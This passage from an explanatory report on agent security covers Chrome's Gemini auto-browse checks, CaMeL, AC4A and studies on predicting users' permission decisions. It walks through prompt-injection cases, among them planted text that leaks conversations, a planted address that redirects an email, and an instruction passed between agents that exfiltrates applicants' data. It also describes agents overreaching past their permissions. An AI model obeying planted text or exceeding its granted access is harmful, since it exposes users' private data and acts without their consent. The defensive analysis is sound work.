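- The agent uses something from the conversation to change the user's browsing state, for example by logging them in to a site.
- Data from the conversation leaves in a web request.

Agents do most of these things in ordinary work, and the danger comes from combining them. Planted text and an outgoing request are enough to leak the conversation. If the agent can also read sites where the user is logged in, an attacker can steal data from those sites too. In another attack, the agent silently logged the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might have entered private information, thinking the account was their own.

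Trail of Bits proposes a strict rule. An agent that has read no sites or files can send requests anywhere. After reading one site, it can send requests only to that site. After reading two or more, it can't send any, because nobody can tell which of them influenced it. Ordinary code could enforce this rule, but the rule would prevent an agent from reading a recipe on one site and buying the ingredients on another. Google wants its agent to do tasks like that, so Chrome needs a way to decide which sites belong to the same task.

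### How Chrome checks each step

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains how the checks fit together:

1. The planning model, a version of Gemini, reads the pages and proposes an action. Google trains it on known attacks and directs it to put the user's instructions ahead of anything on a page. Parker still considers it vulnerable, because it has to read untrusted text.
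2. A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, judges whether the proposed action serves the user's goal. It sees only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content.
3. If the critic vetoes the action, it tells the planning model why, and the planning model tries something else. After repeated vetoes, the agent can return control to the user.
4. If the action leads to a new site, a variant of the critic decides whether that site is relevant to the task. When the planning model has written the address itself, ordinary code also checks that the address is a known, public one. Otherwise the agent could leak private data by putting it in the address.
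5. Some actions also need the user's confirmation.

A separate classifier scans each page for prompt injection while the planning model works, and can stop actions based on a page it flags.

Sites that pass the relevance check go into one of two origin sets. The agent can read sites in the read-only set, and can also click and type on sites in the read-writable set. Chrome doesn't show the model content from any other site, even when that content is in a frame embedded in a permitted page. An attacker who takes over the planning model should therefore be able to get data only from permitted sites and send it only to writable ones. The agent can also use pages that the user has explicitly shared with it.

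The critic resembles Claude Code's reviewer, which also doesn't receive the results that might contain planted text. But the planning model writes the proposal that the critic checks, so an attacker can still influence the critic indirectly. How much the critic can catch also depends on what the metadata contains, which Parker doesn't list. For example, if it contains the site and the button but not the product, the critic couldn't detect the agent adding the wrong item to a basket.

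### Confirmations and saved passwords

Parker describes three kinds of confirmation. The user has to approve any visit to a sensitive site, such as a bank or medical portal, which ordinary code identifies by checking each destination against a list. The user also has to approve any sign-in through Google Password Manager. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or have the user complete the step.

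Google's help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, gives a longer list. Gemini may hand over to the user to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. It is meant to ask before it sends a message, changes the user's data, schedules an event or submits a web form. The tenant from the rental application should therefore be able to notice a wrong attachment before the form goes to the landlord. But the page also warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, so users can't rely on it to ask every time.

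Saved passwords have firmer protection because Google Password Manager fills in the login without giving the password to Gemini. Code published by Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, includes a dialog where the user chooses a saved login, and the permission lasts for a set time. This is similar to 1Password's credential brokering. Users can also let Gemini sign in to a particular site automatically until they remove that permission in the password manager's settings.

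As with 1Password, protecting the password doesn't limit what the agent does after it signs in. The sign-in prompt also can't protect an account already open in the browser. Since July 2026, Google's Gemini Spark agent has been able to use Chrome's signed-in accounts with the user's permission (Sood, 2026, *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*).

Companies can set policies that allow or block auto browse on particular web addresses, according to *Gemini in Chrome*, Google's guide for administrators.

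### Which parts are hard boundaries

| Part of the design | What makes the decision | Type of boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Planning model's resistance to planted text | Gemini | Soft |
| User Alignment Critic | A second Gemini model | Soft |
| Prompt-injection classifier | A model | Soft |
| Choice of sites for the origin sets | A variant of the critic | Soft |
| Keeping the agent within the origin sets | Ordinary code, at least in part | Hard where the browser enforces it |
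| Check for known, public addresses | Ordinary code | Hard |
| Confirmation before visiting a sensitive site | Ordinary code, then the user | Hard for sites on the list |
| Keeping saved passwords from the model | Ordinary code | Hard |
| Confirmation of purchases, messages and similar actions | Code and models, then the user | Soft where a model has to recognise the action |
| Company rules on addresses | The administrator, through ordinary code | Hard |

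The fourth and fifth rows depend on each other. A misled planning model can't gain access to a site outside the sets, but the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the model chooses sites.

### A model still decides which sites are relevant

A user who asks for groceries from "my usual supermarket" hasn't named a website. The planning model proposes one, and the relevance check tests whether it fits the request. The user hasn't explicitly consented to the agent using that site, so this part of the access decision is still inferred from the request.

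Chrome infers which sites are relevant without reading web content, so its inference is safer than the one Comet's agent made after reading the planted meeting invitation. Comet now uses ordinary code to block its agent's access to local files instead of relying on inference.

Keeping web content away from the check does less to prevent overeager actions. If the tenant's folder is missing some payslips, the check could allow the employer's payroll site, which the tenant never mentioned, because it is arguably relevant to finishing the application. The tenant could refuse at a sign-in prompt, but wouldn't see one if they were already logged in.

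Users review a plan before auto browse starts. This may be a better use of their attention than repeated permission prompts, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than they reject such prompts. However, Google tells users that Gemini chooses which sites to use and may share personal information with those sites, so a user who approves the plan hasn't necessarily approved every site.

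### Ingredients from a recipe page

Parker's example of a task that spans sites is collecting ingredients on one site and filling a shopping cart on another. Suppose a user reading a lasagne recipe asks the agent to put the ingredients in their basket at a supermarket where they have an account. The user is also logged in to their email and bank. The recipe page has readers' comments and an advertisement in a frame from another company.

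In the full design, the recipe site would be read-only and the supermarket read-writable:

| Data flow | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients from the recipe to the basket | Allowed | The task needs it |
| Text in the advertisement's frame to the agent | Stopped | The advertiser's site is in neither set |
| Emails or bank details to the supermarket | Stopped | The agent can't read either site |
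| Delivery address from the supermarket to the recipe's comment box | Stopped | The agent can't type on a read-only site |
| Delivery address to an attacker's website | Stopped if the relevance check works | The website has nothing to do with groceries |
| Instructions in a reader's comment to the agent | Possible | Comments are part of the recipe site |
| An unwanted product to the basket | Possible | The agent can act on the supermarket's site |
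| Delivery address to a public product review | Possible | Both are on the supermarket's site |

The origin sets are most useful for protecting the user's email and bank account, because those contain the most sensitive data and the task doesn't need them.

The last three flows stay within the permitted sites, so other checks have to stop them. A comment could claim that the recipe only works with a particular expensive cheese. The critic might well approve the purchase, because the user asked for ingredients, though the user would probably notice the cheese if they checked the basket before paying. Posting the delivery address in a product review has much less to do with the request, so the critic should veto it. The origin sets can't allow the basket but block the reviews on the same site. That would require permissions for individual resources within a site, which the research system AC4A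 provides.

Another approach is to ask the user whenever data crosses between sites. SOPGuard, a defence in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, labels data with the site it came from, tracks the labels as the agent works, and asks for approval before the agent writes labelled data on a different site. It reduced the leaks in BrowserOS to zero in the researchers' tests and slowed the browser by about 2% to 6%. But it would also interrupt the user over the ingredients, and someone who shops this way every week may stop reading the prompt. Chrome's design avoids this by letting the agent move data between permitted sites without asking each time.

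### What Chrome ships

Google has not said clearly how much of the design is in use. According to Parker, the first version tracked only the read-writable set in December 2025. The recipe site would presumably have been in that set along with the supermarket, so the origin limits would not have stopped the agent from posting the delivery address in a comment on the recipe site. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (August 2026) wrote that Chrome limits the agent to relevant origins, but did not mention separate sets for reading and writing.

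In a version of Chromium's code that was public by June 2026, the browser runs a series of checks when a page in the agent's tab tries to move to another site. It applies company rules first, then fixed lists of allowed and blocked destinations. It then lets the agent move within the same origin, and checks other destinations against the list of sensitive sites. If the destination isn't sensitive but is new to the task, the browser can ask Google's server or the user to approve it.

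That last check was off by default, according to a settings file from Chromium. Chromium also describes a trial mode in which the browser queries the server about a new site but only records the answer. Chrome users may still have the check, since Google can turn on different settings for them. The browser also accepts any site that Google's server sends it to, so the critic may already have vetted those sites on the server. The uncertainty mainly concerns pages that automatically redirect the agent to a new site.

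The same settings block one kind of file picker while the agent is working, and give the user control when a download opens a "save as" dialog. The user therefore still makes at least some decisions about local files.

More people have gained access to the agent. The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips* reports that it launched for paying subscribers in the United States. *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by October 2026 subscribers in India could use it on computers and Android phones. Google still calls the agent experimental and tells users that monitoring their tasks is the most important protection, which somewhat reduces the benefit of handing them over.

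### What outside researchers found

In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested whether a malicious page could use an agent to steal data from another site displayed in a frame, or whether a malicious frame could steal data from the page around it. They carried out such a theft in ChatGPT Atlas. In Chrome with Gemini, they found the conditions for one, but the attack would also have needed a successful prompt injection. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* explains that under these conditions the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. Chrome's full design requires it to hide every unrelated frame from the agent, and the result suggests that it wasn't yet doing so. Google may have changed this since.

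*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) reports that hiding frames also leaves a gap. Many sites run scripts from other companies, and these scripts can write text directly into the main page. The browser treats that text as the site's own, so it passes Chrome's check. On 1,270 real web pages, the browser's usual method wrongly attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the main site. An advertisement on the recipe page could therefore reach the agent if a script wrote it into the page instead of loading it in a frame.

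Iqbal built an alternative called INTACT, which records which party created or changed each element. It shows the model one element at a time, so text in an advertisement can't affect what the agent does with the "Add to basket" button. Ordinary code limits each step to what the element can do, and the user has to approve any action on a third-party element. In tests on 1,091 pages, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could at most produce a request for the user's consent. INTACT disrupted 3.7% of tasks. The conventional planner didn't have Chrome's critic or confirmations, so 73.1% is not an estimate for Chrome.

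An attacker can also bypass the origin sets. Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini’s camera, mic, and file access* (2026) describes a bug that let a browser extension with few permissions run its own code in the Gemini panel. The extension could then use the panel's access to local files, the camera and the microphone. Google fixed the bug in January.

Google tests the agent against automatically generated malicious sites and pays researchers up to $20,000 for breaking its security boundaries. Berschadski writes that if an injection tries to hijack the agent, the critic "vetoes the action instantly". That claim is too strong for a check that depends on a model's judgment. Neither Berschadski nor Parker reports how often attacks succeed, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have published miss rates for their reviewers, which give users some evidence of how reliable those reviewers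 are.

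## Predicting a user's permission decisions

Reviewer models like the one in Claude Code's auto mode judge an action against the current request, by default in the same way for every user. But two people making the same request may want to share different data. In November 2025, Wu and colleagues proposed a permission assistant that learns each user's choices about sharing data and makes similar choices for them. The assistant would be separate software that the agent's own model can't reach. The researchers tested how well it could predict users' choices and left enforcement to other work.

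### Twenty questions about an imaginary assistant

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States and excluded two for invalid answers. Participants imagined training a futuristic personal assistant, and each answered 20 questions about what data it could use for requests in areas such as travel, health and finance. For each piece of data, they chose one of four answers: always share, share but ask next time, don't share but ask next time, or never share. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't require. The researchers warned participants that the assistant might collect data it didn't need.

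Participants' decisions depended heavily on the subject of the request. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of the data needed for entertainment requests and 22.2% of the data needed for financial ones. About 85% of participants either shared everything or refused everything within entertainment, and a similar proportion did so for smart-home devices. Only 32% to 44% were that consistent in shopping, finance and travel.

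Wu and colleagues conclude that people's permission decisions are regular enough to predict. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses their data, emphasises that choices vary widely between people and that one person may share their location with one app but not another. Both descriptions fit the data. The assistant can easily predict decisions about sharing film preferences, but decisions involving money are much harder to predict, and mistakes there matter more.

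### Learning from the user and from similar users

The prediction method combines a user's own decisions with those of other people:

1. A collaborative filter, the kind of program that online shops use to recommend products, finds people who have made similar decisions and predicts that the user will agree with them.
2. The assistant keeps only the filter's most confident predictions, which cover 35% of requests. Including the rest made the final results worse.
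3. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives these predictions along with the user's earlier decisions. It also receives some facts about the user, such as their age range, education and trust in AI.
4. The model predicts whether the user would share the data and gives a confidence score.

Unlike the collaborative filter, the language model can predict a user's permission decisions about types of data it has no examples of. This matters because agents keep encountering new types of data.

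To test the method, Wu and colleagues hid some of each person's answers and predicted them from the rest. They counted only "always share" and "never share" answers, which left 7,563 decisions by 181 people. This probably made the test easier, because it excluded "ask me next time", which made up more than half of the answers about necessary data. A real assistant would also have to recognise when a user wants to be asked.

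### What the accuracy figures cover

The assistant predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly. Always predicting "share" would have been right 69.3% of the time, because participants chose to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 cases.

Accuracy depended on how many of the user's earlier queries the assistant could learn from. A query could involve several pieces of data, so even one could provide several permission decisions.

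| Earlier queries available | Accuracy | Shared, out of data the user would refuse | Refused, out of data the user would share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

With no history, the assistant was slightly less accurate than a program that shares everything, though it would have protected most of what people wanted to keep private. A history of one to four queries raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. Most of that gain came from fewer wrong refusals, and the assistant still shared a quarter of the data that users would have refused to share.

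The assistant's accuracy reached 94.4% when it made only high-confidence predictions, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, so the user would have to decide the rest. At this level of confidence, the collaborative filter alone did slightly better, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of requests.

Even a fairly accurate assistant will often make a mistake somewhere in a long task. Suppose the rental application involves ten decisions about the tenant's data. If each has an 85.1% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.851<sup>10</sup>, or about 20%. At 94.4% accuracy per decision, it is about 56%.

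The 56% applies only if the assistant is confident about all ten decisions. In a typical task, it would make two or three of them itself, with about an 86% chance of making no mistakes, and ask the tenant about the other seven or eight.

The errors also aren't independent, because the assistant predicts some people's decisions much better than others'. Its accuracy averaged 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of users and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. At those rates, the chance of ten correct predictions in a row is about 78% for the first group and 3% for the second. The second group had given the assistant less history to learn from, and their choices tended to vary more from one subject to another.

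### Wrongly sharing costs more than wrongly refusing

A wrong refusal usually leaves a gap in a form or leads to a question for the user, but wrongly shared data may be impossible to get back. If the agent leaves out the payslip, the tenant can attach it later, but they can't undo the disclosure if the agent sends the landlord the hospital letter.

The assistant should need more confidence to share an item than to refuse it. Suppose wrongly sharing an item is *k* times as bad as wrongly refusing it, and the user would agree to share it with probability *p*. Sharing has an expected harm of *k*(1 − *p*), and refusing has an expected harm of *p*, so sharing is better only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). If wrongly sharing is nine times as bad, the assistant should be more than 90% sure. If it is 99 times as bad, which seems plausible for a medical record, the assistant should be more than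 99% sure. When the assistant is unsure, asking the user is often better than either sharing or refusing.

Wu and colleagues instead set their collaborative filter so that the two kinds of error were equally common. This is reasonable for an experiment, but few people would want it for their own medical records. Wu and colleagues suggest that a real assistant could use different confidence thresholds for different users and subjects, and could leave out types of data that people disagree about.

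The assistant was cautious with payment details, refusing to share them in 87.5% of the cases where the user would have shared them. It was less careful with employment details, sharing them in 28.6% of the cases where the user would have refused. Rental applications often need both, so an assistant that left them out would be safer but would save the tenant less work.

### Predicting a choice is different from choosing well

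The accuracy figures measure agreement with the user, who may be making a poor choice. Wu and colleagues found that 97% of participants had agreed at least once to share data that the task didn't need. Participants agreed to share such data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was necessary, and still did so about 38% of the time when they recognised it as unnecessary.

An assistant that learns from these answers will learn to overshare, and it will score well on the test for doing so. People may be more careful with real data than with an imaginary assistant's data, but oversharing was also common on phones.

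Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, studied this difference using phone permissions. They asked 307 people to describe their privacy preferences in a few sentences and then decide whether various apps should get access to data such as contacts and location. GPT-4o read each person's description and decided on the same requests. The researchers then showed participants some of its decisions, with reasons.

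In the 611 cases where a participant's decision about allowing access had differed from the model's, participants sided with the model 49% of the time, sided against it 42% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. They sided with it in about 60% of the cases where it had been stricter than they were, but in only 27% of those where it had been more permissive. This suggests that many people allow more access than they would on reflection. The model's explanations may also have persuaded some participants, since they saw its reasoning but no argument for the opposite decision.

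Giving GPT-4o people's stated preferences raised its agreement with individual users from 66.5% to 70.4%. But on clearly unnecessary requests, a Mistral model wrongly allowed access that the user had denied in 8.8% of cases with those preferences and 4.4% without them.

A permission assistant could therefore use a user's past choices to decide when to be stricter than usual, while fixed limits stop it from learning to share data that a task clearly doesn't need. Someone would have to set those limits, and a user who wants to share more would need a way to change them.

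### When users write the rules themselves

Users could also state their preferences as rules, so they don't have to be inferred. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

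Participants used one of three systems. The first asked them to approve every action. In the second, a model reviewed the actions first, allowed eight and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. In the third, participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories before the day began: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

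| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions. Their adjusted blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approval of every action and 14.5 points lower than with the model's review, though only the first difference was reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules led to fewer prompts than approving every action, but didn't reliably save time. The agent completed 94.1% of the necessary actions when users had to approve every action and 96.9% with the model's review. Completion was also high with user-written rules.

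Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most rules didn't decide anything in advance. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that these rules sent back to them. "Allow" rules let only 15 such actions run automatically, and "never" rules blocked 31.

In Yan's experiment, people who had written rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, while people who were asked to approve every action approved 40%. The rule-writers may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment can't show this, because the systems differed in several ways and the rule-writers saw only the actions that their own rules referred to them.

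Some of these approvals may also have been sensible. All 31 rule-writers who were asked let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but it does little harm. Letting the agent read private messages, which 17 of 23 approved, is harder to defend. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked only overreaching actions in this study, but just 10 of the 35 participants chose one.

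Yan also added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, though the results were similar without them. The larger limitation is that participants did not risk their own money or messages.

Yan's results also raise a problem for assistants that learn from past decisions. Before the simulated day, participants said what they would want in various situations. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule later referred an overreaching action to a participant who had said the agent should never take it. Participants approved 24 of these actions. An assistant that learned from the earlier answers would have refused them, while one that learned from the later approvals would have allowed more like them. It isn't obvious which better reflects what those people wanted.

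User-written rules also depend on the system recognising which actions they cover. Yan built a separate classifier that used a model to sort agents' tools into categories by their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have covered. The live study didn't have this problem because Yan assigned the categories beforehand.

### From one decision to a general rule

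A permission assistant could save the user more effort by turning a single decision into a rule. Suppose the tenant lets the agent send October's payslip to the landlord. That approval is consistent with several rules:

- Send this payslip to this landlord.
- Send any payslip to this landlord.
- Send payslips to any landlord who asks.
- Send financial documents wherever a form requires them.

Each rule would avoid more prompts than the one before it, but would also permit more actions that the tenant never considered. One approval isn't enough to tell which rule the tenant had in mind, or whether they had one at all.

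*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for testing ways to involve users in permission decisions. It compares six permission assistants in three scenarios, using software to imitate three kinds of user. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, the evaluation showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

An example from Brigham and colleagues shows why wrong predictions are hard to fix with a better model. Someone emails a user's agent to ask for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and perhaps only the user can tell. If the user approves the request because they recognise a cousin, the agent shouldn't conclude that it can send the details to anyone who asks. But the data it learns from may not show that the user recognised the sender.

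Brigham and colleagues found that input from users can greatly improve privacy and security, and that AI help can make the decisions less tiring. No design was best in every situation. Because they used simulated users, they couldn't measure how often real people would accept a bad rule.

Refusals are ambiguous too. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If the tenant stops the agent from uploading a payslip, they may object to uploading any payslip, or may just have noticed that the agent had chosen the wrong month. Treating every refusal as a general rule would soon make the agent less useful.

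Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, present a model that helps keep predicted permissions consistent when one is nested within another, as access to one email is within access to a mailbox. In their tests, the model never broke this hierarchy, for instance by allowing the narrower access while refusing the broader one. But consistent predictions can still misjudge how far a user meant a particular approval to extend.

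Yan suggests a more cautious way to learn rules. After the user has repeatedly approved messages to one person, the system could propose a rule allowing messages to that person, while still asking about new recipients. The user would have to confirm the rule before it took effect. Confirmation helps guard against rules that only reflect approval fatigue, since a user may read one proposed rule more carefully than another routine prompt. Because the confirmed rule names a specific recipient, ordinary code can enforce it without predicting anything.

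## AC4A and CaMeL: permissions enforced by ordinary code

AC4A and CaMeL are research designs that try to turn permissions like "you can look at my calendar for July" or "don't send my payslip to strangers" into rules that ordinary code can check. This is harder than enforcing a rule that names one recipient. In both designs, a model can request access but can't authorize it. AC4A checks which of the user's resources the agent is trying to access, while CaMeL checks where data came from and who is about to receive it.

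### How AC4A describes a permission

*AC4A* (Access Control for Agents; Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a way to give an agent access to only part of an account, such as one month of a calendar.

The developer describes the application's contents as a tree of resource types. In a calendar, a year contains months and a month contains days, so permission for a year covers every day in it. The developer also lists the actions an agent can take. A calendar might have "read", "write" and "create", where "create" lets the agent add events without changing or deleting existing ones. Each permission allows one action on part of the tree, such as reading July 2026.

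Suppose the tenant from the rental application wants a free afternoon to view a flat, and lets the agent read July 2026. The agent then asks the calendar for October's events:

1. AC4A intercepts the call before it reaches the calendar.
2. A function written by the calendar's developer looks at the dates in the call and works out which permission it needs, which is to read October 2026.
3. AC4A looks up what the tenant has granted for reading, and finds only July.
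4. Another of the developer's functions subtracts July from what the call needs. The two don't overlap, so all of October remains.
5. Because something remains, AC4A blocks the call. Its dashboard shows October as the missing permission, which the tenant can grant or not.

If the agent had asked for 15 July to 15 August, the August dates would have remained after the subtraction, and AC4A would have blocked the whole call. It would also have stopped the agent from adding a viewing in July, because permission to read doesn't include permission to create. In a similar demonstration with Outlook Calendar, Sharma and Grossman granted permission to read June, and AC4A refused both a request to read July and an attempt to add an event in June.

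AC4A applies the same permissions when the agent uses a website. A configuration file links parts of the page, such as the calendar grid or the "Save" button, to resources and actions. AC4A covers the parts the agent has no permission to use before the agent sees the page. An agent therefore can't get around limits on its calendar access by switching from the connector to the browser, the way ChatGPT's agent mode could with Gmail.

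### What AC4A leaves to others

AC4A treats the agent as untrusted, so the calendar rule holds whether the agent is overeager, mistaken or following planted instructions. It trusts the developer's functions and the permissions the user grants. If a function reports that a call needs only January when the call also reads half of February, AC4A will let the extra data through. On web pages, anything the configuration file doesn't mention stays visible, so a forgotten entry exposes data. Sharma and Grossman wrote the file for Outlook without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it. They consider the need to maintain these files AC4A's most significant practical limitation.

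AC4A also controls only the calls and pages that pass through it. An agent that finds a token and calls a service directly, as the one at PocketOS did, could presumably bypass AC4A unless a sandbox blocked the request.

A correctly enforced permission can still allow harm. Permissions last until the user removes them, so an agent allowed to move one appointment could later delete another on the same day. AC4A also doesn't follow data after the agent reads it. If the tenant's agent has separate permission to send email, the July permission doesn't stop it from sending July's appointments to a stranger.

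Narrow permissions take effort to grant. In Sharma and Grossman's flight-booking demonstration, the user separately allowed the agent to read the calendar, read flight details, book the chosen flight and read the credit card. A model can reduce this work by drafting permissions from the user's description or from the task, and the user can then review them. In AC4A's "YOLO" mode, a model instead grants any permission the agent lacks. Sharma and Grossman say this provides no security beyond a log. The code would still enforce the October permission, but only a model would have decided to grant it.

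Sharma and Grossman show that AC4A can enforce its permissions but don't measure how many tasks agents complete with it or how many prompts users have to answer.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL targets prompt injection. Google DeepMind introduced it in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on an idea that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, and Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it divides the work:

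- A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. It never sees the emails, files or web pages involved.
- A quarantined model reads that untrusted content when the program needs something from it, such as an address. It can return an answer but can't use any tools.
- An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. It keeps the quarantined model's answers in variables that the privileged model can't see.

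This arrangement would have stopped the Comet attack. The program for "accept this meeting" would have had no step for opening a folder on the user's disk, and the text of the invitation couldn't have added one.

Using two models isn't enough on its own, because planted text can still change an answer. Willison describes a user who asks an agent to send Bob a document at the address given in meeting notes. If an attacker has planted instructions in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program then runs as written and sends the document to the attacker.

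CaMeL labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that checks the labels and allows or denies the call. Tracking data this way is called information-flow control, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains how labels combine. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted, and anything derived from several private documents is readable only by people who may read all of them. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one report, and Ben, Carla and Dev another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

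### A payslip summary and an address from a web page

Suppose the tenant asks an agent to summarize October's payslip and email the summary to the landlord, whose address is on the flat's listing page. The privileged model might write this program:

```
payslip = read_file("payslip-october.pdf")
page = open_page(listing)
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarize this payslip", payslip)
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the landlord's email address", page)
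show_user(summary)
send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

The interpreter labels the values as it goes:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| payslip | The tenant's disk | The tenant |
| page | An untrusted website | Anyone |
| summary | The payslip | The tenant |
| address | The untrusted website | Anyone |

The fifth line runs because the tenant may read anything derived from the payslip. The interpreter stops at the sixth line because it would send the summary to someone who isn't on the summary's list of readers, at an address that came from an untrusted page. The interpreter has no way to check whether the address is the landlord's, so even if it is, the interpreter either refuses or asks the tenant.

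If the tenant had typed the address in the request, the policies that Kolluri and colleagues describe would allow the email, because both the decision to send it and the choice of recipient would have come from the tenant. The labels provide a way to track whose authority is being used, which Hardy's compiler lacked.

The agent might do most of the work before the tenant finds out that it can't send the email. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking the whole program before any of it runs. If the check fails, the privileged model gets an explanation and can try to write a program that complies. The check can also cover rules about the order of steps, such as requiring approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. The check may reject some safe programs because it only approximates what loops will do.

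### What CaMeL guarantees, and where it can fail

CaMeL is meant to guarantee that untrusted text can't add a step to the program and that every tool call complies with the policies. This guarantee depends on the user, the privileged model and the tools being trustworthy, and on the labels and policies being right.

Kolluri and colleagues point out that information-flow control doesn't protect against the privileged model's own mistakes. If the tenant asks for three months of payslips, the model could overreach and write a program that logs in to the employer's payroll site. No untrusted data is involved, so the interpreter's label checks may let the program run. AC4A would block the login if the tenant hadn't granted access to that site. Unlike CaMeL, AC4A doesn't trust the agent, but it lacks CaMeL's data tracking, so the two designs could complement each other.

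CaMeL's interpreter can also lose track of a label and fail to treat data as private or untrusted when it should, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) showed in *The LLMbda Calculus*. They built an alternative and used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to prove that its label tracking is sound. The proof can't show that a developer labelled the right sources or wrote a sensible policy.

Refusals can leak information too. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves with an example that an attacker who can see the contents of a refused request may learn something about the private data behind it. In that example, revealing only which tool the interpreter refused to call is harmless.

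CaMeL's protection may also fail when one agent gives instructions to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a team of three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. Each agent ran CaMeL without data policies. The first read a database that contained a planted instruction, and the second put the resulting summary into a message to the third. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

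Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately between agents. On their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the fix. The benchmark's attacks therefore rarely exploited the gap, though someone who knew about it could presumably do so more often.

### Tasks that take their steps from untrusted text

Some requests require the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as "pay the bill in this file". CaMeL's privileged model can't read the file, so it can't plan steps that depend on those instructions.

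In one of Garby and colleagues' tests, the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each available tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. With the policies turned off, an attacker who wrote the file could therefore choose which tools were used.

Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, handles such tasks through endorsement. Before reading anything untrusted, the planning model can mark data from a particular source as acceptable for a particular use. Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on banking tasks. In both failures, the user had asked Randori to follow payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Turning off endorsement blocked this attack but, with one of the models tested, reduced the share of ordinary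 tasks completed from 75% to 62.5%. Even when a label records that a bill came from an untrusted file, someone still has to judge whether the bill is genuine.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen face this problem at almost every step, because what they should click depends on what appears. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a program in advance that covered each situation it could foresee. These programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for tasks in a simpler benchmark, and about half of the steps were fallbacks that didn't run. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without this protection.

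An attacker still couldn't add steps to these programs, but could influence which of the existing steps ran. For example, an advertisement could imitate a cookie notice, and a program with a step for closing cookie notices would click on it. Data policies do little to prevent this. A policy can specify who may receive an email, but a click has no fixed meaning, since it might close a notice or delete a file.

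### How much work still gets done

The CaMeL paper said in 2025 that the design "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that combines ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. Tests in 2026 mostly agree about the security but found that CaMeL completed few of the tasks. Garby and colleagues reran it on the banking tasks with two newer models:

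| Model | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |

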